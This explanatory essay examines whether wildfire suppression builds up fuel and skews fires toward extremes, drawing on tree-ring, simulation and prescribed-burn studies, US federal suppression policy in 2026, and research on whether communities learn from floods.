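A levee mainly changes what the next flood could damage, but putting out a wildfire can change the next fire itself, because the unburned fuel stays in the forest. How much this matters depends on the vegetation. The evidence is good for some dry pine forests in the American Southwest, but weak for shrublands and cold, high-mountain forests.

### What burns in a forest

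Fuel is any plant material that can burn, alive or dead. Fallen needles, leaves and twigs form a layer of litter on the ground, with dead branches and logs lying among it. Grass, shrubs and young trees grow above the litter, beneath the crowns of the mature trees. A surface fire burns only the lower layers, and many big trees survive it. A crown fire burns through the treetops and usually kills the trees.

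Surface fires do little harm to ponderosa pine, a common tree of dry western forests, because its bark is thick and its lowest branches are high above the ground. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes how such fires shaped forests in the Jemez Mountains of northern New Mexico. Lightning and Indigenous people started the fires, which burned dead wood and killed small trees, leaving an open forest of large old pines with grass underneath. The next fire had little to burn except grass and a few years' worth of needles.

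Without fire, the litter gets deeper and seedlings grow into thickets. Foresters call these young trees ladder fuels because flames can climb them from the ground to the crowns. The forest also lacks recently burned patches, which have little left to burn and may stop a new fire at their edges. Without these gaps, a fire has an unbroken path through the forest.

### A ceiling on the litter

Litter doesn't build up forever, because it also rots. The ecologist Jerry Olson, in *Energy Storage and the Balance of Producers and Decomposers in Ecological Systems* (1963), described the balance with a simple equation. Let *X* be the weight of litter on a square metre of ground, *L* the weight that falls on it each year, and *k* the rate at which litter decays. Then:

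yearly change in *X* = *L* − *kX*

Just after a fire, *X* is close to zero and nearly all the new litter stays. As the layer gets deeper, more of it rots each year, until decay equals litterfall and the layer stops growing. This ceiling is *L*/*k*. If a fire has burned the ground bare, the amount of litter *t* years later is:

*X*(*t*) = (*L*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*))

*Understanding Ozark Forest Litter Variability Through a Synthesis of Accumulation Rates* estimates that *k* is 0.38 in the forests of the Ozarks, a highland region in the central United States. At that rate, litter reaches 85% of its ceiling five years after a fire and 98% after ten, so keeping fire out for another fifty years would add almost no litter.

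Litter can take much longer to reach its ceiling where it rots slowly. Keane (2008), in *Biophysical controls on surface fuel litterfall and decomposition*, measured litterfall and decay in the northern Rocky Mountains. Each year, 0.057 kg of needles and leaves fell on a square metre of dry ponderosa pine forest, and 0.144 kg fell on the same area of moist western redcedar forest. Decay rates varied with temperature and humidity. The table below combines Keane's litterfall figures with invented decay rates, slow for the dry forest and faster for the moist one.

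| Forest | Decay rate *k* (invented) | Litter after 5 years | After 20 years | After 80 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ponderosa pine | 0.05 | 0.25 kg/m² | 0.72 kg/m² | 1.12 kg/m² | 1.14 kg/m² |
| Moist redcedar | 0.20 | 0.46 kg/m² | 0.71 kg/m² | 0.72 kg/m² | 0.72 kg/m² |

Suppose the pine forest used to burn every 5 years. Its litter never exceeded 0.25 kg per square metre, but after 80 years without fire there is more than four times as much. Now suppose the redcedar forest used to burn every 200 years. Its litter was at the ceiling for most of that time, so there is no more litter when a fire comes 80 years late than when it comes on time. Putting out a fire adds a lot of litter only where fires used to return before the litter reached its ceiling.

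The equation leaves out ladder fuels, which can keep growing for decades after the litter stops getting deeper. In a pine forest they may well matter more than the litter, because they determine whether a fire reaches the crowns.

### Missing fires in the tree rings

A surface fire often wounds a tree without killing it, and the tree grows new wood around the wound. Researchers can tell from the tree's rings which year the scar formed. *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America* uses scars from more than 800 forest stands and landscapes.

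Wion and colleagues studied fire scars from 1,240 trees at 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains, which have been sampled as densely as any landscape in North America. They counted a year as a large fire year if fire scarred trees at 10% or more of the sites. Between 1508 and 1899 there were 102 large fire years, typically three years apart and never more than twelve. The next significant fire came in 1977. At the old pace, the mountains would have had about 20 large fire years between 1900 and 1976. Researchers call this shortfall a fire deficit.

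The three-year interval applies to the mountains as a whole, and any one spot burned less often. For example, if a typical large fire year scarred trees at a fifth of the sites, each site would have burned about once every 15 years on average.

Firefighting caused only part of the deficit. The railroad reached New Mexico in 1879 and brought millions of sheep and cattle, which ate the grass that had carried the fires. The loss of Indigenous burning also removed a source of frequent fire. *Fire regime on a cultural landscape*, a study of 201 fire-scarred trees on the Navajo Nation, found frequent fires until the late nineteenth century and none after 1920. Firefighting then helped keep fire out for most of the twentieth century. Young trees filled the gaps, and loggers removed many of the large trees that were most likely to survive a fire.

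Since 1995, severe fires have turned about 61,000 hectares of the Jemez Mountains, a quarter of the landscape, from conifer forest into treeless land. They also burned 35 of the 110 scar sites, all of which had survived earlier fires. To test whether this could have happened before, Wion and colleagues simulated patches of severe fire like the recent ones and placed them at random across the mountains. The patches burned an average of 38% of the scar sites in 30 years, and every arrangement burned at least one. If fires like these had been normal in earlier centuries, many of the old scarred trees would not have survived to be sampled.

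However, scarred trees are found only where fires spared them, and researchers collected some samples where such trees were easy to find. Severe fires may have been more common in parts of the mountains without scarred trees. To explain the result, severe fires would have had to avoid the sampled sites quite consistently, but a random scatter of patches can't rule that out.

### The dispute over how dry forests used to burn

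Some researchers doubt that fire exclusion has made severe fires much more common in western dry forests. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* (2014) compares past and recent fire rotations, the time fires take to burn an area equal to the whole region. In the Sierra Nevada and the central Rockies, the rotation for severe fire was generally longer in recent decades than in the past, so severe fire was less common. In the Southwest, the recent rotation was 625 years, and the historical estimate was either 828 or 522 years, depending on which areas were included.

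In the Jemez Mountains, severe fire has burned a quarter of the land in 30 years, which implies a rotation of only about 120 years. The Jemez may be an unusually bad case. The 2014 comparison also predates the very large western fires of 2020, and the two studies define severe fire differently.

*Restoring and managing low-severity fire in dry-forest landscapes of the western USA* (2017) raises a different objection. It estimates that only about 14% of western dry forest used to have surface fires less than 25 years apart. The time between fires strongly affects how much fuel builds up when they stop. At the invented decay rate for dry pine used earlier, a forest that burned every 5 years would eventually have 4.5 times as much litter if fires stopped permanently. A forest that burned every 25 years would have only 1.4 times as much, because its litter had already reached 71% of its maximum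 before each fire.

Recent trends in severe fire also differ by region. Earlier research reviewed in *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) found that the area of severe fire had grown in the southern Rockies and in the mountains of Arizona and New Mexico, but not in the northern Rockies, the Pacific Northwest or Yosemite. The Jemez result may therefore hold for much of the Southwest, but not necessarily for every dry forest in the West.

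### Treated and untreated land in the same fire

Comparing past and present fires can't fully separate the effects of fuel and climate, since both have changed. A better test is to compare neighbouring pieces of land in the same wildfire, where the weather is nearly the same but one piece has less fuel.

*Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity* (Kelp, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 places where land managers had reduced the fuel between October 2018 and May 2020, mostly with prescribed fire. All of them were inside 14 of the western wildfires of 2020. The records gave a point and an acreage for each place, so the researchers drew a circle of that size around the point. They then drew a ring of equal area around the circle, and used satellite images from before and after each wildfire to measure how much greenness and moisture the vegetation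 had lost in both.

Severity was 16% lower in the circles than in the rings (95% confidence interval about 8% to 24%). In California alone, it was 17% lower. National Public Radio's report on the study (Eisner, 2026, in *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI*) applies the 16% to any land in California that had burned before, but the figure covers only recent treatments in several states.

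The average reduction also differed by method. Of the 186 treatments, 115 used fire, and these reduced severity by 27%. Cutting and removing vegetation by machine reduced it by 8%, which could be due to chance. Fire burns litter and undergrowth, whereas machines often leave smaller fuels behind, so the difference fits the idea that surface fuel matters.

The true effect may be larger than 16%, because many of the circles probably included some untreated land and a treated patch may have protected the ring around it. Exact boundaries were available for some of the Californian burns, and using them gave a reduction of 36%, though those burns may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kelp and colleagues cite a review by Davis and colleagues of 40 publications, mostly on earlier fires, which found that prescribed burning reduced severity by 62%.

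These results show that removing fuel makes the next fire milder, at least for a couple of years, but not how much milder the 2020 fires would have been if crews had put out fewer fires over the previous century. One recent burn does not turn a crowded forest back into an open one, and a century of extra surface fires would have changed the trees as well as the litter.

### Results from other countries

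Hai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies of firefighting in 50 areas on five continents in *How Does Fire Suppression Alter the Wildfire Regime?* In 38% of the areas, suppression had made fires larger or more intense, or had made extremely large ones more common. In 40% it had not, and for the rest, the studies lacked the measurements needed to tell. Around two-thirds of the results on the number of fires, their frequency or the total area burned showed a reduction, and very few showed an increase. Suppression can therefore make some fires worse without increasing the total area that burns.

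Studies that found suppression led to worse fires tended to cover small areas and long periods. Almost half of them covered more than a century, while 40% of those that found no such effect covered 25 years or less. This is what we would expect if fuel takes decades to build up, since a short study would include the fires that crews put out but miss most of the later consequences. Climate tends to influence fires more across large areas, which may hide the effect of fuel in studies of those areas.

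The review counts study areas without accounting for the size or reliability of each result, so the near tie does not mean the effect is zero on average. Some of the supporting results may also have a cause other than fuel, because crews put out mild fires more easily than extreme ones.

The effects of suppression vary by region. In the Great Xing'an Mountains of northeastern China, suppression led to denser forests with more conifers, and to rarer but more severe fires. In interior Alaska, even after 70 years, land where crews fought fires burned less than land left to burn naturally. Changes in vegetation can also reduce the danger. Without fire, less flammable hardwoods replace pines in some places, and a denser canopy can make the air beneath it more humid.

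### Forests that always burned severely

Spruce and fir forests high in the Rockies grow in cool, damp places where fires were always rare. When a fire occurred, usually in an exceptionally dry year, it killed most of the trees over a wide area. Many lodgepole pines depend on such fires because their cones stay shut until heat opens them. Wion and colleagues note that severe fire is normal in these forests and does not generally destroy them permanently.

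Decades of firefighting may have changed such a forest very little. If fires used to come every 200 years, a century without one is within the normal range, and fuel was abundant long before anyone fought fires there. A severe fire at high elevation is therefore poor evidence that suppression has gone wrong. In the dry pine forest of the Jemez, by contrast, historical patches of severe fire were generally smaller than 300 hectares. Conifer seeds rarely travel more than 100 metres from the tree, so the middle of a much larger patch may remain shrubland for decades or centuries.

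### Chaparral and the Los Angeles fires

Chaparral is the dense evergreen shrubland that covers many hills in southern California. It naturally burns in intense fires that consume most of the shrubs above ground, which then grow back from roots or seeds. Unlike pine forest, it has no open form that frequent surface fires maintain.

Much of the chaparral has no fire deficit either. Crews put out many fires, but people start so many that large parts of it burn more often than they used to. If fires come too often, the shrubs can't recover, and grasses that catch fire even more easily replace them. Letting more fires burn could make this worse.

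In the shrublands that Kelp and colleagues studied, treatments had no clear effect on fire severity. The estimated effect was a 1.4% increase, with a confidence interval from a 9% reduction to a 12% increase. This is only weak evidence about chaparral, because the study grouped all western shrublands together and the treatments included machine work. Kelp and colleagues also cite work by Fernández-Guisuraga and Fernandes in which prescribed burning made later fires in Mediterranean shrublands less severe.

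Fuel built up by fire suppression doesn't explain the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 well. Two wet winters had produced plenty of new growth, and then hardly any rain fell for months. Very strong, dry winds drove the Palisades and Eaton fires out of the hills and into the suburbs, where they destroyed more than 16,000 buildings and killed about 30 people. The wind blew embers far ahead of the flames, and once the fires were among the houses, they spread from one building to the next, so much of the fuel was houses. Less brush might have slowed the fires in places, but a century without surface fires can't be the main cause in a landscape that never depended on them.

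### Fuel, climate and houses

Wildfire losses can rise because there is more fuel, because the weather is hotter and drier, or because more people live where fires burn. A hypothetical valley shows why it is easy to blame one cause for an increase that all three produced. Suppose the valley has $100 million worth of houses and a 1% chance each year of a damaging wildfire, which typically destroys 20% of the houses' value. The expected annual loss is $200,000.

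Fifty years later, the value of the houses has doubled, a drier climate has raised the yearly chance of fire to 1.5%, and extra fuel has raised the share lost to 30%. The expected annual loss is now:

$200 million × 0.015 × 0.30 = $900,000

Losses are 4.5 times as high as before. If crews had let enough small fires burn to keep fuel at its old level, the loss would be $600,000, a third less than now but still three times the original loss. Without the new houses, it would be $450,000. In this valley, housing growth has raised losses more than fuel has, even though the fuel has made every fire worse.

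Real causes also affect each other. Dead wood burns poorly when it is wet, so extra fuel does the most harm in a drought. Hai and colleagues also cite research showing that hot, dry weather shortens how long a burned patch can stop the next fire. Houses make firefighting harder too. Bobbie Scopa, a firefighter for 45 years, explained in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026) that when a fire starts near even a few houses, some of the crew must leave the fire's edge to protect the houses.

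### From the 10 a.m. rule to full suppression

In the 1930s, the US Forest Service adopted the "10 a.m. rule", which required crews to put out every new fire by 10 o'clock the next morning. In 1971 it began to move away from the rule and let some fires burn to benefit the land. In practice, whether it did so often depended on the season. Johanna Nosal, a forester who spent 15 years at the agency, told The Nevada Independent that pretty much every administration she worked under had at least one year when it wanted all fires under control as soon as possible.

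In 2026, the federal government returned to a general policy of putting fires out. On January 12, the Department of the Interior set up the US Wildland Fire Service, which combined the firefighters of four of the department's agencies. In an April 8 memo that Richards (2026) obtained and reported in *Burgum's wildfire mandate*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senior officials to begin the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire on the department's land. Fire officials, rather than land managers, now have the final say over whether a fire may burn.

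The Forest Service, which is in a different department, Agriculture, took the same approach. Its *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026), which Chief Tom Schultz signed on April 28, applies full suppression to every unplanned fire in the national forests. Schultz says the policy does not revive the 10 a.m. rule, because it sets no deadline. Crews may also work indirectly, for example by stopping a fire at a ridge some distance away when the fire's edge is too dangerous. The agency's underlying rules still allow it to manage a wildfire for the benefit of the forest, so a later chief could resume that practice fairly easily.

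Officials give the drought as their main reason. *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn* (Richards, 2026) reports that Interior argued small fires could quickly grow into dangerous ones after a winter with little snow. In the letter, Schultz adds that extreme fires put crews and communities at risk and leave taxpayers with large recovery costs. Brian Fennessy, who leads the Wildland Fire Service, asked critics to name a place in the West where they would want fire on the ground in a year like this.

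Critics reply that the policy adds to the problem it is meant to solve. Dave Calkin, a former Forest Service fire scientist, told Woodhouse in *As potentially significant season kicks off* (2026) that the country had tried for 100 years to make every fire go away and had "failed miserably". Nosal argues that prescribed fire can never cover enough land by itself, so wildfires have to burn some of the fuel. Scopa estimates that full suppression would take another 30,000 to 40,000 federal firefighters and would still fail.

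Policy researchers writing in Resources also see a problem with incentives. Agencies that managed land used to pay at least part of the cost of fighting fires on it, which gave them a reason to reduce fuel. If a separate fire service pays, the agencies can put off that work at someone else's expense, much as a floodplain developer can leave taxpayers with the cost of a flood.

The two sides disagree less than they sound. Fennessy told Woodhouse that "we're not going to suppress our way out of this situation" and wants far more work to reduce fuel. The officials have a strong case for putting out a remote fire in a severe drought, because it could reach a town within days, while the fuel it would have removed might not matter for years. Their case for putting out every fire in a cool, wet year is much weaker. A single year of full suppression probably adds little to the fuel left by a century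 of suppressed fires, but the harm grows if officials make an exception every year.

The policy also changes less than one might expect from its name. According to Scopa, the Forest Service already put out more than 95% of the fires on its land. The new rule affects only some of the remaining few per cent, but those may matter disproportionately, because a fire that managers leave alone for weeks can clear fuel from a large area.

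The severe fire season of 2026 doesn't show whether the policy is a mistake. Fires burned millions of acres in the West, and by July 18 the country was at its highest level of firefighting alert. But an order issued in April could not have added much fuel by July, and the drought began before the order. California, where federal agencies protect about half the land, had an unusually quiet summer under the same policy. The mild season of 2025, when the area burned in the national forests was nearly half the ten-year average, doesn't prove that aggressive firefighting works either. To measure the effect on fuel, researchers would need to compare similar forests under different policies for decades.

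## How suppression leaves mainly the worst fires

Kreider and colleagues compare firefighting to a filter that removes mild fires and lets extreme ones through. Because of this suppression bias, firefighting would make the average wildfire more severe even in a forest where fuel never built up.

### A hundred fires

Suppose 100 fires start in a region, 90 of them mild and 10 severe. Crews put out 98% of the mild fires and 20% of the severe ones. On average, 1.8 mild fires and 8 severe ones remain. The share of fires that are severe rises from 10% to 82% (8 ÷ 9.8), even though there are two fewer severe fires.

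Kreider and colleagues call this *regressive suppression*. A tax is regressive if it takes a smaller share of larger incomes, and here crews put out a smaller share of the more intense fires. Under *progressive suppression*, they would put out a larger share of the more intense fires. For example, they might leave all 90 mild fires alone and still put out 20% of the severe ones.

The table adds an invented cost of $1 million for each mild fire and $50 million for each severe one.

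| Policy | Mild fires left | Severe fires left | Severe share | Average damage per fire | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 90 | 10 | 10% | $5.9 million | $590 million |
| Regressive | 1.8 | 8 | 82% | $41 million | $402 million |
| Progressive | 90 | 8 | 8% | $5 million | $490 million |

Regressive suppression makes the average fire seven times as damaging but cuts total damage by about a third. The two kinds of suppression leave the same number of severe fires, so the share of fires that are severe differs hugely only because they leave different numbers of mild ones.

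The table leaves out the good that mild fires do by clearing fuel. Regressive suppression puts out 88 mild fires that progressive suppression would leave alone, which saves $88 million now. If each of those fires would have prevented more than $1 million of later damage, letting them burn would have been better. We therefore need evidence about fuel, in addition to the filter, to show that suppression raises total losses.

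The example also assumes that a fire is either mild or severe from the start. A real fire can smoulder for a week and turn severe when the wind rises, so some of the "mild" fires that crews put out would have become disasters. This makes progressive suppression riskier than it appears in the table. Kreider and colleagues accept that progressive suppression may not always be practical or safe, and that it becomes harder as the climate dries and people build more houses in fire-prone areas.

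### Ten million simulated fires

Each run of Kreider and colleagues' simulation started 1,000 fires on random days of a 150-day season, and each fire had its own sequence of winds and fuel moisture. The model then burned every fire five times, with different firefighting each time:

- In one version, nobody fought the fire.
- In three regressive versions, crews arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour. They were more likely to fail if the fire was already large or intense. If it escaped, they kept fighting it, but stopped less of it where it burned more intensely.
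- In the progressive version, crews made no initial attack. They fought the fire later and concentrated on its more intense parts, up to the point where no crew could stop it.

The researchers repeated this at 25 levels of dryness, 40 times each, for a total of 5 million fires. They then ran another 5 million, varying the amount of fuel instead.

The Composite Burn Index scores fire severity from 0 for unburned land to 3 for the most severe effects. The most aggressive suppression raised the average score by 0.21 points and more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. Without suppression, the same rise in severity would take 102 years of drying at the pace expected if greenhouse gas emissions stay very high. In the simulations that varied fuel, the rise was 0.22 points, equal to 102 years of fuel build-up. Progressive suppression lowered the average score by 0.03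 to 0.04 points, equivalent to going back 14 to 17 years.

The comparison with a century of fuel build-up uses an average rate for the western United States. Where fuel builds up faster, it would match the filter's effect sooner. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the filter matters more than fuel in a place like the Jemez Mountains, where a long absence of fire changed the forest itself.

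Suppression also concentrated the burning in a few fires. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under the most aggressive suppression, but only 4% without suppression. The 91% figure is realistic. *The fire suppression bias*, a summary of the research, reports that the 1% of fires that escape suppression by the US Forest Service make up 98% of the area burned.

The 4% is more doubtful because the simulated land had continuous fuel, with no rivers, roads or old burns to stop a fire, so a great many unsuppressed fires could grow large. By contrast, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) simulated Mediterranean landscapes and found that large fires accounted for about 82–85% of the burned area without suppression. Strong firefighting reduced that share and cut the total area burned by up to 89%. Much of the concentration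 seen in real forests might therefore exist even if nobody fought fires.

### Why burned area doubles faster

As the simulated climate dried, the area burned each year doubled every 14 years under the most aggressive suppression, every 39 years without suppression, and every 44 years under progressive suppression. When fuel increased instead, the area doubled every 19, 94, and 133 years, respectively.

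Suppression still reduced the total area burned, even though that area grew faster with suppression than without it. Suppose 10,000 hectares of a region would burn each year without firefighting, but crews limit this to 500. After 39 years of drying, the area that would burn each year without firefighting has doubled to 20,000 hectares. The area that burns with firefighting has grown almost sevenfold, but only to about 3,400 hectares.

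*Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026), a brief for land managers from the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network, explains the faster growth. In moderate conditions, crews stop nearly every fire. As conditions get worse, more fires become too intense to stop, and because so few escaped before, even a modest number of escapes is a large relative increase. In this model, the area burned with suppression can never exceed the area burned without it, because the simulated crews can only make a fire smaller. The growth in area burned with suppression must therefore eventually slow down.

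Kreider and colleagues worry about the rate because people adapt to the amount of fire they consider normal. A town used to 500 hectares a year may be badly prepared for 3,400, even though a town without firefighters would have faced far more all along. This is a real drawback of suppression, but the town has also had decades of less smoke and fewer burned houses.

### Evidence from real fires

The evidence from real fires is indirect. Crews put out some fires even in remote wilderness, so researchers have almost no unsuppressed land for comparison. Firefighting records are also poor for the many small fires that crews stop quickly. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, a 2025 review, notes that long-term monitoring of suppression's effects is still rare.

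The model also treats each fire as if no earlier fire had burned there. Kreider and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low, since heavily suppressed land would accumulate more fuel. This buildup is likely in dry pine forests, but less likely where fuel was always plentiful.

*Effects of changing wildfire management strategies* (Iniguez, Thode and colleagues, 2021) compared 735 fires larger than 404 hectares in Arizona and New Mexico. Crews had tried to suppress 493 of them. Managers had let the other 242 burn to benefit the land or had lit them on purpose. For each fire, the researchers calculated the average size of the severely burned patches, giving larger patches more weight. The median was 10 hectares for the suppressed fires and 2.3 hectares for the managed ones. The maximums were 7,561 and 581 hectares.

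The filter would produce this pattern, but so could the managers' choice to let fires burn when the weather was mild. The comparison shows that managers can often pick fires that will do little harm, but it can't show how severe the suppressed fires would have been if nobody had fought them.

More recent data also seem consistent with the filter. *Spatial and temporal changes in wildfires and their attributes* (Montazeri, Abatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared western US fires in 1992–2006 with those in 2007–2020. The yearly number of fires fell by 31%, while the area burned rose by 40%. Fires larger than about 50,000 hectares became more than twice as common.

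However, a filter can only remove fires, so it can't explain why there are more giant ones. It can't explain much of the fall in numbers either. The count includes every recorded fire larger than 0.04 hectares, apart from some the researchers excluded for inconsistent reporting, so a fire that crews stop at half a hectare is still in the data. Montazeri and colleagues attribute the smaller number of fires to fire prevention and their larger size to a hotter, drier climate. *Evolving fire frequency in the western United States* also links much of the fall to people starting fewer fires.

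Firefighting can also make an escaped fire milder. In *Severity of a megafire reduced by interactions of wildland fire suppression operations*, Harris, Farris and colleagues (2024) mapped what crews did across 133,000 hectares of California's 2021 Dixie Fire. They used a statistical model to estimate how severely the same land would have burned without the crews or without earlier fires. Where an earlier fire had been mild and crews did little or nothing, severity was 38% lower than it would have been without that earlier fire. Severity was lower still where crews also worked intensively inside the old burn, often by burning off fuel ahead of the main fire when conditions were favourable.

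The Dixie result complicates the idea that suppression acts as a filter, because the simulated crews could shrink an escaped fire but couldn't make the rest of it burn less severely. It also supports Kreider's case for allowing mild fires, since the crews did best where one had already burned. However, the result comes from one fire, which the researchers chose partly because they could reconstruct what the crews had done.

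*Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* (2026) challenges the fuel explanation. It found no relationship between the years since the last fire and the share that burned at high severity, and it attributes fire behaviour mainly to weather. If weather largely determines severity, the filter matters even more, because crews stop fires in mild weather and lose them in extreme weather. But the study also found that fire of every severity is still less common in the groves than it was before 1910, when suppression policies began. Severe fire can therefore make up a larger share of all fire even as its total amount falls.

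### What the mild fires would have done

The loss of mild fires can matter even when total damage falls. A severe fire leaves fewer living trees to drop seed and less shade for seedlings, as Kreider explains in The Conversation. A mild fire opens space for new plants but spares many parent trees. If nearly all mild fires disappear, a forest has few chances to renew itself under good conditions, and species better suited to a warmer climate have few such chances to move in. The benefit varies by species, though. In the sequoia groves, mild prescribed fires did little to help young sequoias establish themselves.

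Firefighters also lose experience. Crews who put out small fires get plenty of practice at initial attack but very little at guiding a fire safely for weeks. In western states, large fires that managers allowed to burn lasted 52 days on average, compared with 11 for suppressed ones. Iniguez and colleagues recommend expanding managed fire gradually so that local staff can learn how to do it. They did not measure how much skill crews had lost, but the concern is reasonable, and people have raised a similar one about operators of automated systems who handle only the hardest cases.

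Suppression may also affect what the public thinks of fire. Someone who has only seen fires that destroy towns has little reason to think a fire could be useful. Kreider and colleagues argue that this reduces support for letting mild fires burn, which leads to more suppression and an even more extreme set of fires. Their simulation did not test this, but Iniguez and colleagues list perceived public pressure among the things that discourage managers from letting a fire burn. In 2009, federal guidance gave managers more freedom to let fires burn. They did so with more fires, but the total area that burned this way did not change significantly.

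The same disagreement came up in 2025, a year before the agency's full suppression policy, when a letter from Forest Service chief Tom Schultz called for crews to put out fires "as swiftly as possible". Kreider said in KUNC's *Should we suppress wildfires 'as swiftly as possible?'* (2025) that this would reduce risk in the short term and increase it later. The fire historian Stephen Pyne was less worried, because the letter called for direct attack only when it was safe and "feasible", which left room for other methods. The letter also endorsed mapping blocks of land bounded by roads and ridges, where crews can let a fire burn and still contain it. Kreider supports this mapping, which would let managers suppress fires aggressively near houses and let more of the mild ones burn elsewhere.

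## Whether people and organisations learn from small failures

Stopping small floods can leave people less prepared for large ones only if people learn from the small ones. The same applies to preventing a firm's minor accidents or a trainee's mistakes. The evidence that people learn from such failures is mixed. People often take precautions after a flood, but many give them up within a few years, and the precautions help much less against a flood far bigger than the last one. Rocket builders seem to have learned more from large failures than from small ones. Trainees who make mistakes cope better with unfamiliar tasks, but people who escape harm by luck can become more willing to take risks.

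### An equation for flood memory

Researchers in socio-hydrology, the study of how water and societies affect each other, often treat a town's memory of floods as a number that rises with each loss and decays between losses. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, use a simple year-by-year version:

- in a year without flood damage, memory falls from *E* to *E* − *λE*
- in a year with flood damage, memory rises from *E* to *E* + *χD*

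Here *D* is the share of property the flood destroys, *χ* sets how much memory a given amount of damage adds, and *λ* is the share of its memory the town loses in a dry year.

Suppose *χ* is 1 and *λ* is 0.1, so that half the memory fades in about six and a half years. One town has a small flood every 5 years, which destroys 5% of its property. Another has a large flood every 50 years, which destroys 50%. Over 50 years, both towns lose the same amount. Once the pattern has settled down, their memories look like this:

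| | Small flood every 5 years | Large flood every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Memory just after a flood | 0.145 | 0.503 |
| Memory after 4 dry years | 0.095 | 0.330 |
| Memory just before the next flood | 0.095 | 0.003 |
| Average memory | 0.119 | 0.100 |

The averages are close, so in this model people learn hardly any more from small floods than from large ones for the same total damage. The advantage of small floods is their timing. The second town has the stronger memory for about 15 years after its flood, but it has forgotten almost everything by the time the next one arrives.

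Memory is useful only if it reduces damage. In the model, it does so when people receive a warning and act on it:

damage after a warning = *D* × *α*^*P*

*P* is preparedness, which in the simplest version equals memory, and *α* is the share of the damage that would remain if preparedness were 1. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and the same large flood threatens both towns when their memories are at their lowest. The town used to small floods loses 43% of its property and the other loses almost 50%. Experience has saved the first town 7% of its property, but the small floods that provided it caused losses totalling 50% over the previous half-century. With other numbers the gap would be smaller, and preparedness can also save lives. Still, people can learn something useful from small floods and lose more in them than the lesson is worth.

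People can also prepare because they trust the forecasters. Sawada and colleagues add this trust to the model, where it rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. A town that has forgotten every flood may therefore still respond to a warning if earlier warnings were reliable. In one of their simulations, a run of false alarms reduced this trust, and a severe flood some years later did extra damage even though forecasters had predicted it. Real-world evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. One study they cite found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, while an experiment on decisions about icy roads found hardly any effect.

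### Insurance after a flood

American insurance records don't support the memory equation's assumption that a bigger loss leaves a stronger memory. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) examines how many people held flood insurance before and after floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. The federal government sets the premiums and doesn't raise them for a house that has flooded, so a change in the number of policies should mostly reflect a change in demand.

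In communities that flooded between 1990 and 2007, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then fell, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the pre-flood level. The same rise and decline followed when another flood hit the same community.

The rise in insurance purchases was about the same whether the flood's cost per person was above or below the median. If this also holds for minor floods, people could learn from them with far less damage than from major ones. But every flood in the study was serious enough for a disaster declaration, and a flood that only wets a few cellars may not persuade anyone to buy insurance.

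People also responded to floods they had only seen on television. Communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one increased their insurance coverage by about a third as much as the flooded one did. They did so whether or not the flooded place had a similar flood history, which suggests that viewers weren't considering how relevant the news was to their own risk.

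The later decline looks like forgetting, but it could also come from newcomers who never saw the flood. The evidence on newcomers is inconclusive. Coverage fell faster in communities with growing populations, but counties where many people moved in did not differ clearly from the rest.

Another explanation is that federal rules require people who accept disaster aid to keep flood insurance for three years. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, found that coverage in New York's official 100-year flood zone rose after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but the increase disappeared after three years. The types of policy chosen suggest that many people bought insurance only because the aid rule required it. If so, they had not learned much from the storm, and forgetting it was not why they cancelled.

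Just outside the zone, the increase lasted for around a decade. Before Sandy, there were about 78 insurance policies for every 100 houses inside the zone but only 26 in the first 250 metres outside it, where people may have thought they were safe. The storm then flooded about 30% of the buildings in that strip. Insurance was also cheaper there, which made it easier to keep. Even so, the difference suggests that a flood changes behaviour for longer when people learn something new from it.

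People may be able to learn without suffering a real loss. Cai and Song (2015), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, found that playing a game with simulated disasters raised farmers' purchases of real weather insurance by 46%. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also had a strong effect, and when farmers received both, the information mattered more than the game.

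### The second flood in the same place

Comparing two floods in the same place can help show whether people learned to reduce the damage itself, which insurance records can't. The Rhine flooded parts of Germany in 1993 and 13 months later, in 1995. Damage fell from €767 million to €256 million, although the second flood was slightly more severe. Households had more than doubled the number of precautions they took, such as securing oil tanks and putting up mobile barriers, and the authorities were better organised.

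*Adaptation to flood risk* (Kreibich, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2017) compares eight pairs of floods, including one pair on the Rhine. The researchers chose pairs in which the second flood did much less damage than the first, so the study shows that people can learn a lot from a flood, but not how often they do.

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) is a larger collection that also includes failures. It compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts, and the two events in each pair were on average 16 years apart. Vulnerability fell between the two events in 80% of the pairs. The first event probably explains only part of this, because forecasting and emergency services have improved in many places that had no recent disaster. The collection has no comparison group of such places.

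In seven pairs, the second event was much more extreme than the first and almost always did more harm. For example, a rainstorm expected about once in 24 years caused €6 million of damage in the Swedish city of Malmö. A few years later, a storm expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers, flooded basements across the city and caused €66 million of damage. Defences built for the first event may do little once the second exceeds their design standard.

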